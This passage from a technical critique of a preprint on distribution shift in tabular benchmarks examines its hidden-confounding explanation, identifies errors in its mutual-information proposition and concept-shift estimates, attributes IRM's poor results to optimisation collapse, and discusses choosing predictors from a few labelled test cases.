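Restricting XGBoost to causal covariates did not make it more stable. Its accuracy fell by 11.3 points between the training and new environments, compared with 8.2 points when it used all the covariates. The drop could mean that the relation between the causal covariates and the outcome changed, or only that the new environment contains more borderline cases. Either way, the result provides no evidence of the stability that was supposed to compensate for discarding the other covariates.

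### The case for hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounders whose distribution shifts between environments. As in the frailty example, there may then be no useful invariant predictor, and covariates that are not causes can help predict the outcome as proxies for the confounder U.

In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X within each environment, but environments with higher X have lower Y because a hidden confounder, U, raises X and lowers Y. A regression on the pooled data incorrectly learns the falling trend, as do IRM, VREX and Group DRO. In a related simulation, with Y = X − 2U plus noise, the mean of U was −2 or 2 in training and 0 or 4 at test time. The error fell as the number of proxies for U rose from 0 to 20. These experiments show that hidden confounding can produce the observed pattern, but they don't show that it caused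 the results on real data, because the confounder was built into the simulations.

The preprint also offers a theoretical argument in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is the corresponding quantity when C is already known. Let φ be the features a model computes from X, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Proposition 4.2 states that, if U affects both X and Y, and either X affects Y or Y affects X, then

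I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information the features contain about Y within environments, and the second is the part of the features' information that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues base their advice to learn relations specific to each environment on this formula.

The formula is wrong in general. The chain rule for mutual information gives an additional term,

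D = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) = I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y),

which must be added to the right-hand side. When X affects Y, the proof uses two inequalities to remove it. One is I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ), which means that D is at least 0. The other is I(φ; E | Y) ≥ I(φ; E), which means that D is at most 0. Both can hold only if D is exactly 0. The proof derives them from open and blocked paths in the causal graph, but a graph only shows which variables are independent, not whether conditioning makes a dependence stronger or weaker. The case where Y affects X has the same problem.

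A simple example shows the error. Let E be a fair coin, U = E, X = U and Y = X, and let the model predict Y by X. The prediction is always right, so I(Y; Ŷ) is 1 bit. But nothing varies within an environment, so both terms in the formula are 0 and it gives 0 bits.

In this example U affects Y only through X, but the formula is still wrong if we add a direct effect and some noise. Suppose X copies U with a 10% error rate, and Y copies X in 90% of cases and U in the other 10%. Using X to predict Y is then right 99% of the time, and I(Y; Ŷ) is 0.92 bits, but the formula gives 0.39 bits. It misses more than half of the information because much of what X reveals about Y comes from differences between the environments.

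The conference slides still contain both pairs of inequalities and the equality, now called Theorem 2. In the final abstract, Reddy and colleagues also say they prove that environment-specific relationships are needed. The three hospitals in the frailty example show that such relationships can be needed, but the proposition does not prove it.

Even with the missing term restored, the identity would describe only the environments over which E varies, not a new one. Mutual information also does not distinguish correct predictions from consistently reversed ones. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a binary classifier that is always wrong can have the maximum mutual information with the label and an accuracy of 0%. A correlation that reverses in a new environment has this effect.

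The preprint's claim about proxies also needs qualification. According to Proposition 4.3, adding an informative covariate reduces concept shift, which is I(Y; E | X), the information the environment E provides about Y once X is known. The proof assumes that conditioning on E reduces the dependence between Y and the new covariate, but conditioning can also increase it. Suppose that X is irrelevant and U has four equally common levels. Levels 1 and 2 occur only in environment A, and levels 3 and 4 only in environment B. Y is 1 at levels 2 and 3 and 0 otherwise, while a proxy W is 1 at levels 2 and 4 and 0 otherwise. Without W there is no concept shift, because Y is 1 half of the time in both environments. But Y equals W in A and 1 − W in B, so adding W raises the concept shift to 1 bit. Proxies often help, but researchers need to check that each proxy's relation to the outcome is similar across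 environments.

### Concept-shift values that are too large

Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much the real datasets shift. Most of their concept-shift values are near 2, which is impossible for a binary label. Such a label contains at most 1 bit of information, so the environment cannot provide more than that about it. Measuring in natural units would lower the limit to 0.69.

The preprint's other estimates allow a rough correction. By the chain rule, concept shift equals

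I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E),

and the preprint reports all three terms.

| Dataset | Reported concept shift | Value implied by the other three estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments (education) | 0.37 | 0.25 |

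The implied values depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them, but they are at least possible. They suggest that the relation between covariates and outcome changed much less than the preprint reports. A likely source of the error is the estimation method, which was designed for continuous variables. Reddy and colleagues' published code for the conference version still uses the same package, npeet. The conference slides show no concept-shift values, so they neither repeat nor correct the preprint's.

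Even correct values would not show that hidden confounding is the cause. In the running example, the distribution of Y given X₁ and X₂ shifts because a changes, although there is no hidden variable. Similar shifts can occur in real data. Reddy and colleagues mention that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. These rules directly change how a household's circumstances determine whether it receives food stamps. They need not affect the covariates, in which case they are not a confounder.

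Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders. For food stamps, it listed local economic conditions, public assistance policies, cultural attitudes to welfare and regional health care. These suggestions are plausible, and it would be surprising if tables like these had no hidden confounders. But the list doesn't show how much of the difference in accuracy these candidates explain.

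### Rival explanations

Hidden confounding is one of several reasons why ordinary training might do well, and the reasons make different predictions.

A tabular dataset may lack some causes of Y, whether or not they are confounders. Covariates related to the missing causes should then improve accuracy in both the training and new environments, as the arguably causal covariates do. This improvement cannot show whether the missing causes also affect the measured causes.

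Hidden confounding can explain why a search for invariance gains nothing, but not why IRM did so much worse than ordinary training. In the simulation with a hidden confounder, IRM made the same mistake as ordinary regression. With all covariates, however, it was 8.4 points behind the ordinary neural network in new environments.

The tuned experiments in the preprint point to an optimisation failure. Reddy and colleagues tried 100 hyperparameter settings for each of three methods on five datasets, selected the settings by validation accuracy in the training environments, and then repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Average accuracy in new environments was 80.89% for the ordinary neural network, 79.64% for Group DRO and 65.48% for IRM. This comparison did not include XGBoost or VREX.

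On the diabetes data, tuned IRM had a mean accuracy of 42.54% in the training environments, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. In the new environment, the mean was 43.48% and the standard deviation was 31.9 points. The means and standard deviations would be almost exactly these if two of the five networks always predicted "no diabetes" and the other three always predicted "diabetes". The share of people without diabetes would then be about 87% in the training environments and 83% in the new one.

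IRM's penalty makes such a collapse possible. A network that gives every case even odds has a penalty of 0, and a tiny deviation from those odds determines which label it predicts for everyone. On the food stamps, income and unemployment data, IRM's accuracy was the same for every seed to two decimal places, which also suggests constant predictions. If all five diabetes networks had predicted the more common label, IRM's overall average would have been about 73.3%, and its gap to ordinary training would have been half as large.

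These results provide little evidence about whether invariant features generalise, because the networks apparently did not learn any. VREX probably had a similar problem in the untuned experiments, since its accuracy was only 59.74% even in the training environments. XGBoost reached 81.24% there with causal covariates alone, so restricting a model to stable information does not have to lower accuracy that much. Group DRO, which trained successfully once tuned, came within 1.3 points of the ordinary network.

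If test shifts are mild, so that the relation between Y and the non-causal covariates hardly changes, dropping those covariates only loses information. The methods that predict best in training should then also predict best in new environments. With all covariates, the five methods do rank in the same order in both.

The tuned ordinary neural network lost only 1.2 to 4.4 points between the training and new environments, depending on the dataset. The higher frequency of diabetes in the new environment could by itself explain the largest loss, on the diabetes data, because always predicting "no diabetes" would lose about 4.7 points. The datasets may therefore contain few of the changes that invariance protects against. The small implied concept shifts in most of them also fit this explanation.

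The direction of causation also matters. Reddy and colleagues classify 11 of the 16 benchmark datasets as ones where the covariates cause the outcome, and in the other five, causes of the outcome far outnumber its effects. ERM fails in the running example because it uses X₂, an effect of Y, and it has less opportunity to make that mistake when few covariates are effects. But in simulations with 50 covariates and varying proportions of causes and effects, Reddy and colleagues found that standard models remained strong, though no method was best everywhere. The scarcity of effects therefore probably doesn't fully explain why standard models do well on the benchmarks.

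**Mislabelled covariates.** Nobody knows the true causal graph behind these tables. A cautious list of causal covariates can leave out real causes, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. Such omissions would explain why the arguably causal covariates add so much. The list may also include covariates that are not causes, or that affect the outcome only in some environments. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings are stable when variables are misclassified, so a few wrong labels are unlikely to explain the results on all 16 datasets. But reclassifying covariates cannot add causes that were never measured.

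**Diverse training environments.** ERM can also learn a nearly invariant predictor without an invariance penalty. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, identify the shift across training environments as one reason ERM sometimes beats specialised methods. In the running example, the extreme case is an equal mix of environments with a = 1 and a = −1. The correlations of X₂ with Y then cancel, so pooled regression returns exactly X₁, the invariant predictor, and IRM cannot improve on it.

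None of this explains why XGBoost did better than the neural network, since both use ERM. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that boosting implicitly finds groups of cases within which predictions are robust to hidden confounding. It shares a first author with *When Shift Happens*, and its slides start from the same faulty equality, so any step that depends on that equality needs a new proof. XGBoost differs from IRM in both model type and training objective, so the ordinary neural network is the better baseline for judging IRM.

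Optimisation failure has the most direct evidence of these explanations. It applies to IRM and probably VREX, but not to the weak results with causal covariates. Missing causes combined with mild shifts most easily explain those results. The available experiments cannot separate the effects of missing causes and mild shifts, because both make additional covariates useful in training and test environments. An informative test would use a dataset with well-established causes and a known, large change in how the other covariates relate to the outcome.

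### When a few test outcomes are available

Kostin and colleagues study a setting where the analyst has plenty of data from the training environments and a few labelled cases from the new one, so does not have to guess how large the shift will be. Partial causal knowledge provides a list of candidate covariate sets, and the new cases help the analyst choose among them.

In one example, the task is to predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population with a different mix of skin tones. The analyst knows that the first symptom's relation to the disease is different in this population, but does not know whether the second's is. The candidate sets of predictors are the two causes alone and the two causes with the second symptom. If the second symptom's relation to the disease has not changed, leaving it out wastes information.

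For linear regression, the number of labelled cases needed depends on Δ, the gap in risk between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. With k candidates, a constant multiple of log(k)/Δ cases is enough if the training data are plentiful and the covariates do not shift too much. Simple cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, 1/Δ is 10 and 1/Δ² is 100. Kostin and colleagues also prove that with substantially fewer than log(k)/Δ cases, no algorithm can reliably match the best candidate, even with unlimited training data.

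In linear structural causal models, large shifts produce large gaps between predictors, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environment has changed a lot. In the running example, X₁ beats the old regression by 2.5 at a = −1, and a handful of outcomes would probably be enough to detect this. At a = 0.3 the gap is only about 0.1. Detecting it would take many more outcomes, but choosing the wrong predictor would do little harm.
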